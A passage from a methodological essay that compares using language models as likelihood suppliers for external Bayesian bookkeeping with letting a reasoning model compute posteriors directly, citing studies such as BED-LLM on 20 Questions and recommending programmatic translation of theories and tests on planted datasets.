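In one current approach to updating, the language model supplies only individual probabilities, such as the chance of one observation under one theory, and ordinary code combines them by Bayes' rule. In a competing approach, a reasoning model with a code environment reads the theories and the data and produces the posterior itself.

One reason to do the bookkeeping outside the language model is that the arithmetic is then certain to be right. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* compared people, off-the-shelf language models and an assistant that applied Bayes' rule in a recommendation task with 624 users. The Bayesian assistant was the most accurate, at 81%. Breaking a question into parts also helps with other kinds of estimate. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* found that combining a model's estimates for small subgroups of a population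 worked better than asking about the whole population.

External bookkeeping also records each score by theory, wording and observation, so a researcher can find and reread the report that produced a 4-nat gap. It prevents a theory's probability from dropping to zero because a model oversimplified an integral. Its weakness, which Chen and colleagues identified, is that exact arithmetic on faulty likelihoods gives a precise but unreliable posterior.

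Filbry and colleagues argue for the second approach. They tested it on 20 Questions against BED-LLM, a framework by Choudhury and colleagues. In BED-LLM, the model proposes candidate animals and questions, but the only probability it supplies is how likely the answer to a given question is to be "yes" for a given animal. Code outside the model combines these probabilities into beliefs and calculates how informative each question would be. The alternative was a single prompt that told a reasoning model to list possible animals, work out the most informative question, and ask it. Three current open models found the animal about as often with the single prompt as with BED-LLM, and sometimes more often. Filbry and colleagues conclude that strict frameworks like BED-LLM may no longer be necessary.

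That result is about winning the game. A player can ask good questions with a rough idea of which animals remain, but someone who reports that a theory has a 90% chance of being true needs the 90% to be right. BED-LLM also gives every animal still on its list the same probability, so it isn't a strong example of tracking probabilities carefully.

Unlike summed log-probabilities, a reasoning model can recognise that "9 p.m." and "nine" are the same time and leave the difference out of the calculation. It can also notice that ten reports came from one diary and avoid counting them as ten independent observations. But the wording can still influence it earlier, when it judges how probable a theory makes an outcome, and it makes that judgment within a long chain of reasoning that may differ on every run. The commercial interface to Gemini returned only a summary of that reasoning. Reasoning also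 uses more compute, and the open models kept checking a correct posterior for thousands of tokens after finding it.

Filbry and colleagues recommend lighter frameworks in which the model does the updating but an explicit set of beliefs persists between conversations, so that people can inspect it.

For theories stated in words, it seems best for the model to translate each theory into a program and for code outside the model to run the programs and multiply the results. Comparing the programs written from different wordings of the same theory then measures the wording error that enters during translation. Theories that are hard to write as programs still need token scores, with tempering and a rule for when not to rank them.

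A researcher with the resources should run both approaches on the planted datasets and keep the one that recovers the truth more often. If both recover it but disagree about the real data, the planted tests can't show which is right, and the researcher should report both posteriors.
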